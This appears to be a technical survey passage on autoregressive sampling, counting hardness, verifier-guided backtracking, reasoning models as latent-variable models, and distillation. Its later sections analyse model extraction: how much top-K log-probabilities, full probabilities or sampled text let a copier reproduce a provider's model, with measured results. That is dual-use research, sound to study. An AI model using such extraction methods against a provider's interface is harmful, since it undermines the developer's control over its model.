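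A sampler can use counts to draw a solution one variable at a time. Three of the five solutions have x1 = 1, so the sampler sets x1 to 1 with probability 3/5. If it does, two of the three remaining solutions have x2 = 1, so it sets x2 to 1 with probability 2/3. If x2 is also 1, it sets x3 to 1 with probability 1/2. The solution 111 therefore has probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5, as does each of the other four. In effect, the counts define an autoregressive model of the solutions.

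To turn samples into counts, we run the calculation backwards. Suppose a sampler returns random solutions of any formula we give it. About 3/5 of its solutions to the full formula have x1 = 1. We fix x1 = 1, sample solutions of the remaining formula, and find that about 2/3 have x2 = 1. We fix x2 = 1 as well, and half of the next samples have x3 = 1. The product of these ratios is 1/5. This is the single solution 111's share of all solutions, so there must be five solutions. At every step we fix the more common value, so the ratio is at least about 1/2 and we can estimate it well from a moderate number of samples.

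### How errors accumulate

A formula with n variables needs n ratios, and their errors multiply. If every ratio is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± epsilon/(3n), the count is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± epsilon. Ignoring logarithms, this takes on the order of n^2/epsilon^2 draws per ratio, or n^3/epsilon^2 in total. But independent errors partly cancel, and Vigoda notes that a finer argument by Dyer and Frieze reduces the total's dependence on n from n^3 to n^2. For example, with 100 variables and ratios of 1/2, taking 10,000 draws per ratio, or a million in total, gives a typical error of 1% in each ratio and about 10% in their product.

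Errors in the counts bias the sampler. If every count can be off by 0.1%, each next-bit probability can be too high by a factor of about 1.002, and after 100 bits the sampler can produce a solution 1.22 times as often as it should.

Vigoda's proof removes this bias by rejection sampling. The sampler fixes one bit at a time, so it can compute the probability p(x) of producing a solution x by multiplying the next-bit probabilities it used. It then keeps x with a probability proportional to 1/p(x), so every solution is equally likely to be produced and kept. With counts accurate to 0.1%, it keeps about 80% of its solutions.

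One-way sampling needs accurate counts. If the counts may be wrong by 10%, the bias can reach a factor of (1.1/0.9)^100, or about 500 million, and rejection sampling may discard almost every sample.

### Why the 1994 separations survive

Kearns and colleagues found classes of distributions for which one program is easy to learn and the other is hard. This is consistent with the equivalence, because turning samples into counts requires fresh draws from every smaller instance. Someone who has the formula can get these draws by fixing some variables and running the sampler on what remains. A learner that has only draws from the target can keep those that begin with the chosen bits and discard the rest, but if the bits are evenly spread, a given prefix of t bits turns up about once in 2^t draws. Of a million draws, about one matches a given 20-bit prefix, so for 100-bit strings, 80 ratios are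 still unknown.

Learning a generator first does not help if the generator cannot be made to start its output with chosen bits. For the hidden coin, an efficient method for doing this would give the probability of each bit of a number given the bits before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole number, so the method would provide an evaluator. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no efficient method exists.

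The signature class shows why an evaluator does not always yield a generator either. Its evaluator handles only complete strings, but to choose the next bit, a sampler needs the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. If an efficient program could compute those totals, anyone could sign a message by working out the signature's 2,048 bits one at a time. An autoregressive model provides an evaluator for prefixes, which is much more powerful than one for complete strings.

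The equivalence also assumes that we know the instance. Kalavasis and colleagues used signatures to build a class in which exact counting and exact sampling are both easy when we know which member we have, but learning to sample from an unknown member is infeasible when we have only draws from it.

### What small next-token models cannot represent

An autoregressive model may be unable to represent a distribution even when learning is not an obstacle. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) considers models that compute each next-symbol probability in polynomial time and whose parameter count grows at most polynomially with the length of the text.

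Suppose that every text consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Checking a complete text is easy. But no text begins with an unsatisfiable formula, so a correct model must give every such formula probability zero before the assignment begins. One could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by multiplying the next-symbol probabilities along it.

The paper assumes that some problems in NP have no circuits of polynomial size (NP ⊄ P/poly). Satisfiability is then one of these problems, so no model of the permitted kind represents the distribution correctly. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either. It also implies the assumption behind the hardness of evaluating OR circuits, that #P has no small circuits. The argument applies to the best possible model of each size, so more training data or longer training would make no difference.

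The difficulty depends on the order of the text. If the assignment came first, a model could write random bits and then add clauses one by one, choosing only clauses that the assignment satisfies. All of its next-symbol probabilities would be easy to compute.

The paper discusses two alternatives to standard autoregressive models. An energy-based model gives each complete text a weight, like the weight of an Ising configuration. It can represent the formula texts, but there is no efficient way to sample from it. A latent-variable model first generates a hidden variable and then the visible text. It is easy to sample from, but it cannot efficiently compute the probability of a visible text.

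Randomness inside the model can have a similar effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, describes how a model could write a random prime of n digits. Before each digit, the model tries random completions of the digits so far until it finds a prime, then gives that prime's next digit a probability of 100%. Every n-digit prime is equally likely to be written, but the model is no longer useful for computing a prime's probability. There are 143 three-digit primes, so the true probability of 101 is 1/143. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the digits of 101 gives 1 about once in 143 attempts and 0 otherwise, so only the average over many attempts approximates the true probability.

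### Conditioning on how a text ends

People often want texts with a property that only shows at the end, such as programs that pass a set of tests. Suppose we want only the tiny model's texts that end in "cat". "The cat" has probability 0.42 and "a cat" has 0.08, so 84% of the texts we want begin with "the". A simple approach is to generate text as usual but forbid any token that breaks the rule. This makes "the" the first token only 60% of the time, because the restriction doesn't take effect until the second token.

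To get 84%, the sampler has to consider how the text could continue when it chooses the first token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case. We multiply the probability of each complete text by a score and rescale the results to sum to 1. Scores of only 1 and 0 impose a condition, and other scores make some texts more or less likely. The value of a partial text is the average score of the complete texts that the model would write from there. The sampler is exact if we multiply each next-token probability by the value of the text it leads to and then rescale. In the example, "the" has a value of 0.7 and "a" has a value of 0.2, so their weights are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Rescaling gives "the" a probability of 0.42 / 0.50 = 84%, as required.

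Values play the same role as the counts in the 1986 equivalence, and they can be just as hard to compute. For example, a model can easily write two random large primes, by the method above, and then their product. But sampling only the texts that end in a particular 2,048-bit number requires factoring that number.

Drawing complete texts and discarding the unsuitable ones always gives the right distribution, but it may take far too long. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a model that generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, where the condition is that c never appears. A string of 100 letters meets this condition with probability (2/3)^100, or about 2 × 10^-18. A sampler with exact values needs only 100 steps, choosing a or b with equal probability at each step.

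In practice, the values come from a trained network called a process verifier, which makes mistakes. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in "a" by 10%. The sampler then picks "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The total variation distance from the target is only 0.024 for one letter, but it is about 0.19 for 100 letters and about 0.98 for 10,000. Rejection sampling, as in Vigoda's proof, would correct the result, but it would keep only about one string in 130 at 100 letters and one in 10^21 at 1,000.

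### Backtracking

In 1989, Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found a way to avoid this problem in approximate counting. Their sampler sometimes erases the last bit it set, so it follows a random walk up and down the tree of partial solutions. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted this walk to language models in an algorithm called VGB.

At each step, VGB has a one-half chance of leaving the text unchanged. Otherwise, it adds a token or removes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for it times the verifier's value for the longer text. The weight for removing the last token is the verifier's value for the current text. For complete texts, VGB uses the true score instead of the verifier's estimate.

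Suppose the verifier gives both "the" and "a" a value of 0.5 in the "cat" example. A one-way sampler would begin with "the" 60% of the time. After "the", VGB adds "cat" with weight 0.7 and goes back with weight 0.5, so it continues 58% of the time. After "a", the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, so it continues only 29% of the time. The walk therefore goes back more often from "a", the less promising beginning, even though the verifier gave both the same value. In the long run, 84% of the walk's visits to complete texts are to "the cat".

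This proportion is exact. Each link in the tree joins a partial text to a text with one more token. The link's weight is the model's probability of the longer text times the verifier's value for it. Because this weight is the same in both directions, the random walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete text has only one link, whose weight is the text's probability times its true score. Errors in the verifier affect how long the walk takes and how often it visits complete texts, but not the relative frequencies of those texts.

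If the verifier's values are always within a constant factor of the true values, a walk of about H^2 steps is enough for texts of H tokens, up to logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at a partial text, so the algorithm needs about H runs on average, for a total of about H^3 steps. A refinement that Thomas Hayes and Sinclair published in 2010 reduces the total to about H^2.

Trained verifiers may be badly wrong about some texts, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse a verifier whose errors are small only on average over the texts that the target produces. In this case, they guarantee only that the algorithm's probability is not much lower than the target's for most such texts, so the two distributions may still differ.

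To save time in their experiments, they stopped at the first complete text, which can bias the results. In the example, stopping there gives "the cat" 75% of the time, still closer to 84% than the one-way sampler's 60%. They used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, to write test cases for a Python function, and compared VGB with a one-way sampler guided by the same verifier. VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths, with an error of 70 compared with the one-way sampler's 92, and did about equally well on the types of objects and the number of distinct test cases. In another task, the model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e. Another language model judged the sentences produced by backtracking more coherent than those produced by forbidding tokens that contain an e. The improvements mostly required extra computation.

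Hayes and Sinclair asked whether any method could use fewer than about n^2 queries for strings of length n. Golowich and colleagues answered in June 2026 that none can, except by logarithmic factors, if the only information about the target comes from approximate values. With exact values, about n queries are enough. A verifier's errors therefore raise the number of queries per token from roughly constant to roughly proportional to the length of the text. Methods that extend many partial texts in parallel, duplicating the good ones and dropping the bad ones, also make about n^2 queries but can do so in about n rounds.

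Knowing more about the target can reduce the number of queries needed. If the target is one of M known distributions, Golowich and colleagues' algorithm needs only about n × √(log M) queries, because each surprising answer rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. They present this as a simple model of test-time training, in which a language model's weights are updated while the system works on a single problem. The algorithm has to go through all M candidates, so it saves queries but not necessarily computing time.

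The original walk is still used for counting. *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) Time* (2026) applies it to counting independent sets, which are sets of points with no connections between them, in graphs whose points split into two groups with connections only across the groups. The paper uses the walk to turn coarse estimates of the counts into samples, then computes accurate counts from the samples.

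### Answers reached through reasoning

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the reasoning and the answer together is still a product of token probabilities. But different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer alone is

P(answer) = sum over all reasoning texts r of P(r) × P(answer | r).

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* calls a model that reasons before it answers a latent-variable model, with the reasoning as the hidden part. Sampling an answer is easy, since we can let the model reason and keep only the answer. Computing the answer's probability directly is infeasible, because it requires summing over every reasoning text that could precede the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible reasoning texts of 1,000 tokens.

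Suppose that a model can produce only three reasoning texts for some question, and that one possible answer is 12.

| Reasoning text | Its probability | Probability of answering 12 after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.63. If we could not list the reasoning texts, we could draw 1,000 answers and calculate the fraction that were 12, with a typical error of 0.015. We could also draw 1,000 reasoning texts, have the model compute the probability of 12 after each one, and average the results. This reduces the typical error to a little under 0.01 because it removes the randomness of drawing the final answer.

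Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower bound, as with a variational autoencoder, and here the bound is 0.53. Tewari derives the evidence lower bound for hidden variables in general, and this is the special case where the hidden part comes from the model's usual distribution. The bound is loose because reasoning that ends in 12 differs from the model's reasoning as a whole. The first text makes up half of all reasoning but 71% of the reasoning that leads to 12.

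The estimates are good when the answer is fairly common, but they can be badly wrong when it is rare. Suppose one reasoning text in a million leads to a certain proof with probability 0.9, and each of the others leads to it with probability 10^-12. The proof's true probability is about 9 × 10^-7. A sample of 1,000 reasoning texts will almost certainly miss the one with probability 0.9 and give an estimate of 10^-12. The average of the estimates from many such samples would be right, but the typical estimate is far too low, as with the model that writes primes.

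Importance sampling uses a second model, which is given the answer and proposes reasoning texts that might lead to it. Each proposal r contributes P(r) × P(answer | r)/Q(r), where Q(r) is the second model's probability of proposing r. In the example, an ideal second model would propose the first text 71.4% of the time. That text would contribute 0.45/0.714 = 0.63, and so would each of the others, so a single proposal would give the exact answer. But an ideal second model has to sample reasoning conditioned on a given answer, which is the problem that led to factoring above. With a poor second model, the estimates are still correct on average if it can propose every relevant text, but individual estimates have large errors.

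Under the assumptions of the earlier sections, no efficient method can compute the probability of an answer for every reasoning model. Suppose a model picks a random assignment of n variables in its reasoning, then answers with a formula made of random three-variable clauses that the assignment satisfies. Every assignment satisfies exactly seven eighths of all such clauses, so each solution of a formula contributes equally to the formula's probability. Computing that probability exactly requires counting the solutions, which is #P-hard, even though the model generates each token easily.

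Computing an answer's probability can be infeasible even when the evaluator only has to be accurate on typical answers. For example, a reasoning model could run the hidden-coin generator in its reasoning and give only the resulting number as its answer. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, no efficient method without the factors of N can approximate the probabilities of typical answers for every such model.

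## What token probabilities tell a copier that sampled text does not

One way to copy a language model is distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of the original (the teacher). These outputs can be the teacher's token probabilities, text it has sampled, or both.

### The soft and hard objectives

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard distillation objectives. Both start from a prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the teacher has written so far. The soft objective minimises the KL divergence of the student's next-token distribution from the teacher's, averaged over prefixes. The hard objective uses only one token, a*, sampled from the teacher, and raises the student's probability for it, q(a*), by minimising -log q(a*).

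The hard loss, averaged over the teacher's draws, equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy. That entropy doesn't depend on the student, so the same student minimises both the average hard loss and the KL divergence.

Suppose that after "the", the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the student currently gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The soft loss is 0.041 bits. The hard loss is 0.32 bits if the sampled word is "cat" and 2.32 bits if it is "dog", or 0.922 bits on average. Subtracting the teacher's entropy of 0.881 bits from that average gives the soft loss of 0.041 bits.

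Training on sampled tokens (the hard objective) is noisier than training on the teacher's probabilities (the soft objective). Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.8. Training adjusts the scores that the student converts into probabilities. Under the soft objective, the correction to the score of "cat" is always proportional to 0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1. Under the hard objective, it is proportional to 1 - 0.8 = +0.2 when the teacher writes "cat" and to 0 - 0.8 = -0.8 when it writes "dog". The average is still -0.1, but 70% of the draws raise the score when it should fall. The standard deviation is 0.46, so it takes about 21 draws for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the correction.

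Wang and colleagues add that the two objectives can produce different students when data are finite and the student is small. In their experiments, a mixture of the two worked better than the soft objective alone, even though the student matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own texts. They attribute this to exposure bias. A student trains on prefixes that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, where one mistake can lead to prefixes it never learned to handle. Training on a sampled token pushes the student toward a single choice, which helps where only one token is right, such as an operator in a derivation. This effect depends on having few draws per prefix, because thousands of draws would show the teacher's whole distribution.

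### The price of a probability in draws

A copier who sees only text can estimate a token's probability, p, by submitting the same prefix many times and counting how often the token comes next. After m draws, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(p(1 - p)/m). Reducing this error to 10% of p takes 100 × (1 - p)/p draws.

| Probability of the token | Draws for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|
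| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 |

One reported probability replaces all 9,900 draws. The draws also provide estimates for every other token at the same position, but the next position has a new prefix and needs new draws. Repeating this for a 1,000-token text would take 9.9 million draws, while a model can compute all the probabilities for a finished text in a single pass.

An interface that reports probabilities only for the tokens it draws falls between these two extremes. A token with probability 0.01 takes 100 draws on average to appear, and the copier then has its exact probability.

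These figures overstate how much sampled text is needed to train a student, because the student does not need an accurate estimate at every prefix. It can combine evidence from many similar prefixes.

### Three levels of information

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculate how much each kind of output helps a learner that cannot combine evidence in this way. Their teacher receives one of S inputs and samples one of A labels, with probabilities that depend on the input. The learner gets n independent examples and must reproduce the teacher's label probabilities for every input. Its error is the total variation distance between its probabilities and the teacher's, averaged over inputs weighted by how often they occur.

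The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee for every teacher, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column applies the formulas to 1,000 inputs and 100 labels.

| What the learner sees with each input | Error after n examples | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled label | √(SA/n) | 1 billion |
| A sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 10 million |
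| The probabilities of all labels | S/n | 100,000 |

With labels alone, the error comes from sampling noise. If the S inputs are equally common, each one appears in about m = n/S of the n examples. The error in each label's estimated frequency shrinks as 1/√m, and the errors over all A labels add up to about √(A/m) = √(SA/n).

If each label comes with its probability, the learner knows that probability exactly after seeing the label once. The remaining error comes from labels it has never seen. A label with probability p stays unseen through m draws with probability (1 - p)^m, so it contributes p(1 - p)^m to the expected total probability of unseen labels. This product is largest when p is about 1/m, where it is roughly 0.37/m. The A labels together therefore contribute at most about 0.37 × A/m, which is proportional to SA/n.

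A learner that sees the full distribution needs to visit each input only once, so it makes errors only on inputs it has never seen. For S inputs and n examples, the same calculation gives an error of at most about 0.37 × S/n.

These rates are for the worst-case teacher at each sample size. If no input or label is rarer than some fixed level, the errors in the second and third rows fall exponentially, because every input and label soon appears in the sample. Zhao and Zhu also show that a learner with labels alone can reach an error proportional to 1/n if the teacher almost always gives the same label to the same input. Probabilities are therefore most useful when the teacher spreads its choices over many labels.

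A student becomes biased if it multiplies the hard loss on each sampled label by that label's probability, which is a natural way to use the extra information. A label with probability p already appears in a fraction p of the examples, so the weighting makes its influence proportional to p^2. In the example with "cat" at 70% and "dog" at 30%, the student would assign "cat" a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, and more data would not correct this. Zhao and Zhu avoid the bias by minimising the squared difference between the student's log-probability and the reported one.

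For a language model, each prefix is an input, and there are more possible prefixes than examples anyone could collect, so all three guarantees are vacuous. A real student still learns because it generalises from one prefix to another and has usually learned the language before distillation starts. Zhao and Zhu leave both effects to future work, so their rates explain why the levels differ but do not predict how much text a copier needs.

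### What interfaces return

In 2023, OpenAI had a model at each of the three levels of access. Zhao and Zhu noted that GPT-4's interface returned only text, while an earlier interface for GPT-3 had also returned the log-probability of every generated token. Anyone could compute the full distribution for GPT-2 because its weights are public.

Model providers commonly report the probabilities of the K most probable tokens at each position. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists K = 20 for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini and K = 5 for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It lists no probabilities for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude.

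The developers' own documentation for late 2026 shows a similar division:

| Developer | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Anthropic, Claude | None |
| Google, Gemini on Vertex AI | The chosen token and its top alternatives |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Where probabilities are available, the format in OpenAI's *Create a model response* has fields for each token's log-probability and a list of alternatives. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported server errors when they asked several GPT-5 models for two or more alternatives.

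Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Claude but ignores requests for log-probabilities. By contrast, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and the software library LangChain documents a limit of 20 alternatives. However, a user's post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer Gemini interface lacks the option.

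If a reasoning model's interface hides the reasoning, a copier who receives the answer's token probabilities still doesn't know the full prefix they are conditioned on.

Decoding rules such as top-k sampling, which Liu and colleagues describe as common in these interfaces, also limit what a copier can learn from text. A token that the system removes never appears in the text, no matter how many samples the copier collects.

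### What a top-K answer leaves open

A list of the 20 most probable tokens covers a tiny part of a vocabulary of more than 100,000. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much uncertainty such a list leaves about the full distribution.

They first consider an interface that returns raw scores. As in an Ising model, a token's weight is e raised to its score, and its probability is proportional to its weight. A copier that sees the top K scores can compute the ratios between those tokens' probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves, because the normalising sum includes the hidden tokens. The copier knows only that each hidden token's weight is no larger than the smallest listed weight.

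Many distributions are compatible with such an answer. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have essentially no probability. At the other, each has the same weight as the last token on the list. The total variation distance between these two extremes is

U = (V - K) × w / (Z + (V - K) × w),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, w is the smallest listed weight and Z is the sum of the listed weights. U is also the largest share of probability that the hidden tokens can have. Nie and colleagues prove that no two compatible distributions are further apart. The listed tokens keep the same ratios in every compatible distribution, so if the hidden tokens have a total probability of t in one and s in another, the distance between the two is at most the larger of t and s.

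Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the interface returns the top two, with weights 8 and 1. The eight hidden tokens have weights of at most 1 each, so U = 8/(9 + 8), or about 0.47. At one extreme, the hidden tokens all have weight 0, and the listed tokens have probabilities 8/9 and 1/9. At the other, the hidden tokens all have weight 1, so the listed tokens have probabilities 8/17 and 1/17, and each hidden token has probability 1/17.

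Now suppose the hidden weights add up to 1, and the interface reports normalised probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, instead of raw scores. The copier can subtract these from 1 to find that the hidden tokens share exactly 0.1, but it cannot determine how they share it. One compatible distribution gives all 0.1 to the third token and another gives it all to the fourth, so the largest distance between compatible distributions is 0.1. In general, the ambiguity with normalised probabilities equals the total probability of the hidden tokens, provided there are enough of them.

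With a real vocabulary, the gap between the two cases is much larger. If the 20th token has a ten-thousandth of the listed weight, the roughly 152,000 hidden tokens could together have 15 times the weight of the whole list. Nie and colleagues measured 3,200 positions for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that they had trained further on mathematics problems. At K = 20, U averaged 0.908, while the hidden tokens' actual share of the probability averaged 0.176. Lengthening the list of raw scores to K = 100 only lowered the average U to 0.809.

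The 0.176 figure applies to the interfaces described above because they report log-probabilities. A copier who uses these interfaces knows, on average, where more than four fifths of the probability lies at each position.

The copier also has to decide how much probability the student should give to the hidden tokens. Giving them none risks an infinite KL divergence, as with the coin that never lands tails, while giving them too much wastes probability if they are negligible. In the ten-token example with raw scores, setting aside 18.7% gives a loss of 0.30 bits at each of the two extremes, and no other choice does better against both. For the mathematics model at K = 20, the same calculation gives an unavoidable worst-case loss of at least 0.78 bits per token on average. The true minimum may be higher, since these two extremes need not be the worst cases for KL divergence.

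A copier can narrow the range if it has the public model from which the developer trained the teacher. It can then assume that training raised no hidden token's score by more than some margin. With a margin of 1, U fell from 0.908 to 0.492. But the assumption may be false. A margin of 5 gives a U of 0.752, and even then at least one hidden token's score rose by more than the margin at 21% of positions.

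The theorem covers a single answer at a single position, but a copier can query the same position repeatedly. According to Google Cloud, the token that Gemini chooses may lie outside the list of top candidates, and the interface reports its log-probability separately. Each time this happens, the copier learns the exact probability of one token hidden from the list. Repeated draws at the same prefix tend to reveal the more probable hidden tokens first.

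Answers at different positions may also be related, because one set of weights produces them all. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which restricted interfaces leaked facts about a model's final layer. They also cite a 2025 proof by Golowich, Liu and Shetty that an efficient algorithm can learn any low-rank language model from its full token probabilities. A model is low-rank if a few rows of its table of log-probabilities determine all the others. Matching the teacher's probabilities is a different goal from acquiring its skills, which Nie and colleagues measured separately.

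### Adding probabilities to the 1994 model

A learner in the 1994 model receives only samples. In the second of Zhao and Zhu's three levels, each sample also comes with its exact probability, which an autoregressive teacher could compute by multiplying its token probabilities. Whether this helps the learner depends on the class of distributions.

Token probabilities would make noisy parity easy to learn. At the noise rate of 0.1 used earlier, the last bit would have probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, so the learner could correct every error. It could then find the secret subset by Gaussian elimination, using only slightly more draws than there are bits, and write both a generator and an evaluator.

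A copier that sees only text could do the same if it could choose the prefix. It would submit the same opening bits 25 times and take the majority of the last bits, which would be wrong for about one in six million prefixes. The 1994 learner cannot do this because it has no control over how its draws begin. For noisy parity, then, being able to repeat a prefix matters more than seeing probabilities instead of text, which reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 25.

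For the hidden coin, how much the learner can work out from a probability depends on its precision. With N = 21 and the numbers used earlier, every draw has probability 1/4 or 1/12, depending on whether it is a square. A few digits are enough to tell the two kinds apart, so the learner could estimate the coin's bias and write the short generator that it otherwise cannot find. With exact values, the learner could also factor N. The two probabilities add up to 4/((p - 1)(q - 1)), which here is 1/3, so (p - 1)(q - 1) is 12. Since pq is 21, p + q must be 10, and the primes are 3 and 7. With the primes, it could write an evaluator too. For a 2,048-bit N, this calculation would need probabilities accurate to about 600 digits, far more than a language model's interface reports.

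Token probabilities would not make pseudorandom pairs (x, f_k(x)) easier to learn. Every pair has probability 2^-n, and the next-bit probabilities are 1/2 for each bit of x and 1 for the correct value of each bit after that, so the learner could work out these numbers from its draws alone. Letting it choose x would not help either, because f_k looks random even to algorithms that choose their inputs. If one-way functions exist, a teacher can therefore answer every question about its token probabilities and still be infeasible to copy. The 2025 proof about low-rank models must rely on structure that these pairs lack.

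## Copying a language model: measured results from probabilities and from text

Ordinary language models are much easier to copy than the pseudorandom pairs at the end of the last section. Students often learn much of a teacher's skill, and researchers have measured how much they learn from token probabilities and from sampled text. Nie and colleagues, who calculated the ambiguity of a top-K list, also compared several kinds of access to the teacher in one experiment. The students that learned from text did much better, but they also saw parts of the teacher's behaviour that the other students did not.

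### A teacher of grade-school mathematics

The teacher is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It was further trained on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems with worked solutions, which raised its score on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student starts from the same base model as the teacher did.

Nie and colleagues measure skill by the share of the teacher's 40.6-point gain that a student acquires. A student that scores 26.9%, for example, has acquired (26.9 - 4.0)/40.6, or 56%. They separately measure how closely the student's token probabilities match the teacher's, using the KL divergence from the teacher on held-out Wikipedia text. They also trained a reference model on Wikipedia text without the teacher, and its divergence is 1.037 nats. A student with a divergence of 0.010 nats has closed 99% of the gap between the reference model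 and the teacher.

Some student models train on existing text, either Wikipedia articles or GSM8K prompts, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. Their targets cover either the full distribution or only the K most likely tokens. Another student trains without probabilities on 2,000 solutions that the teacher generated. The figures are averages over three training runs.

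| What the student learns from | Training text | KL divergence (nats) | GSM8K score | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K probabilities | Wikipedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 28% |
| Top-K scores and their ranking | Wikipedia | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7% |
| Full probabilities | Wikipedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K probabilities | GSM8K prompts | 0.016 | 8.8% | 12% |
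| Full probabilities | GSM8K prompts | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56% |
| The teacher's solutions | GSM8K | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96% |
| Solutions and probabilities | GSM8K and Wikipedia | 0.39 | 45.7% | 103% |

The choice of training text mattered almost as much as the number of probabilities available. Switching from Wikipedia to GSM8K prompts added 41 points to the recovered gain when full probabilities were used. Switching from a top-K list to full probabilities added 45 points on GSM8K prompts.

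KL divergence is a poor measure of skill here. The student that trained on the teacher's solutions recovered nearly all of the gain, yet its divergence is 48 times that of the student with full probabilities on GSM8K prompts. The 99% of the gap that the latter student closed was measured on Wikipedia text, not on mathematics. That student also started from the teacher's base model and never trained on Wikipedia, unlike the reference model, so part of the match may have been there from the start. Nie and colleagues treat the 99% figure only as a check that the student has not drifted. The figure does not show that the student nearly matched the teacher's probabilities while solving problems, and the difference between 26.9% and 44.6% suggests that it did not.

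The student with top-K probabilities on Wikipedia ended up further from the teacher than the reference model was, but it still recovered 28% of the gain. This method preserved the teacher's most probable token at the expense of the rest of the distribution. In a related run with lists of 20 tokens, it matched the teacher's most probable token at 81% of positions, compared with 76% for the method that also learned the ranking.

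Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher model trained on 374 short Python problems. This training had raised its pass rate on 200 test problems from 2.0% to 29.0%. Student models recovered 46% of this gain when trained on the teacher's top-K probabilities, 44% when trained on its full probabilities, and all of it when trained on programs it generated. The difference between the first two figures is well within the variation between runs, so the full probabilities brought no measurable benefit over the top-K ones.

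### Which parts of a solution the student sees

At any single prefix, sampled text cannot contain more information than the teacher's probabilities, because anyone who has the full distribution can sample tokens from it. Nie and colleagues note similarly that a copier who reads the probabilities, samples a token, appends it and queries the teacher again is in effect generating the teacher's text.

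The students in the experiment also learned from different prefixes. Those trained on the teacher's solutions saw what it writes after each line of its own working, through to the answer. Those trained on its probabilities saw its predictions only at positions in the prompts, so they could learn how it would begin a solution but not how it would continue from its own intermediate results. The 40-point difference between full probabilities and solutions therefore reflects both the different prefixes and the difference between learning from probabilities and learning from text.

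One could separate the effects of signal and coverage by having the teacher write 2,000 solutions, then training one student on the sampled tokens and another on the teacher's full distribution at every position of the same solutions. Any difference between these students would come from the signal. Comparing the second student with one trained on full distributions for the prompts only would measure the effect of coverage. The student in the last row of the table comes close to this test, but it also trained on Wikipedia text. It scored about 6 points higher than the student trained on solutions alone, which is suggestive given a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each.

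### Sampled tokens and probabilities on the same prefixes

Wang and colleagues compared the two signals on the same teacher-written prefixes, using other models and tasks. The table gives average scores across several benchmarks for each pair of models.

| Teacher and student | Sampled tokens | Full probabilities | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion to 1 billion parameters | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
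| Qwen2.5, 7 billion to 3 billion | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion to 1.5 billion | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion to 1.3 billion | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Training on probabilities did better in three of the four pairs, and training on sampled tokens did better in the other by 0.6 points. Before distillation, the Llama student scored 14.4 and its teacher scored 57.6. Training on probabilities closed 20% of that gap, and training on sampled tokens closed 5%. For the Qwen2.5 pair in the second row, probabilities closed 34% and sampled tokens 37%. Sampled tokens never had an advantage close to the 40 points that the teacher's solutions had in the GSM8K experiment. This suggests that most of that advantage came from coverage, although only the direct comparison on GSM8K could confirm it.

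Some of the mixtures change the weights by position, with more weight on the sampled token where the teacher is confident and more on the full distribution where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. Reversing this rule made the students worse.

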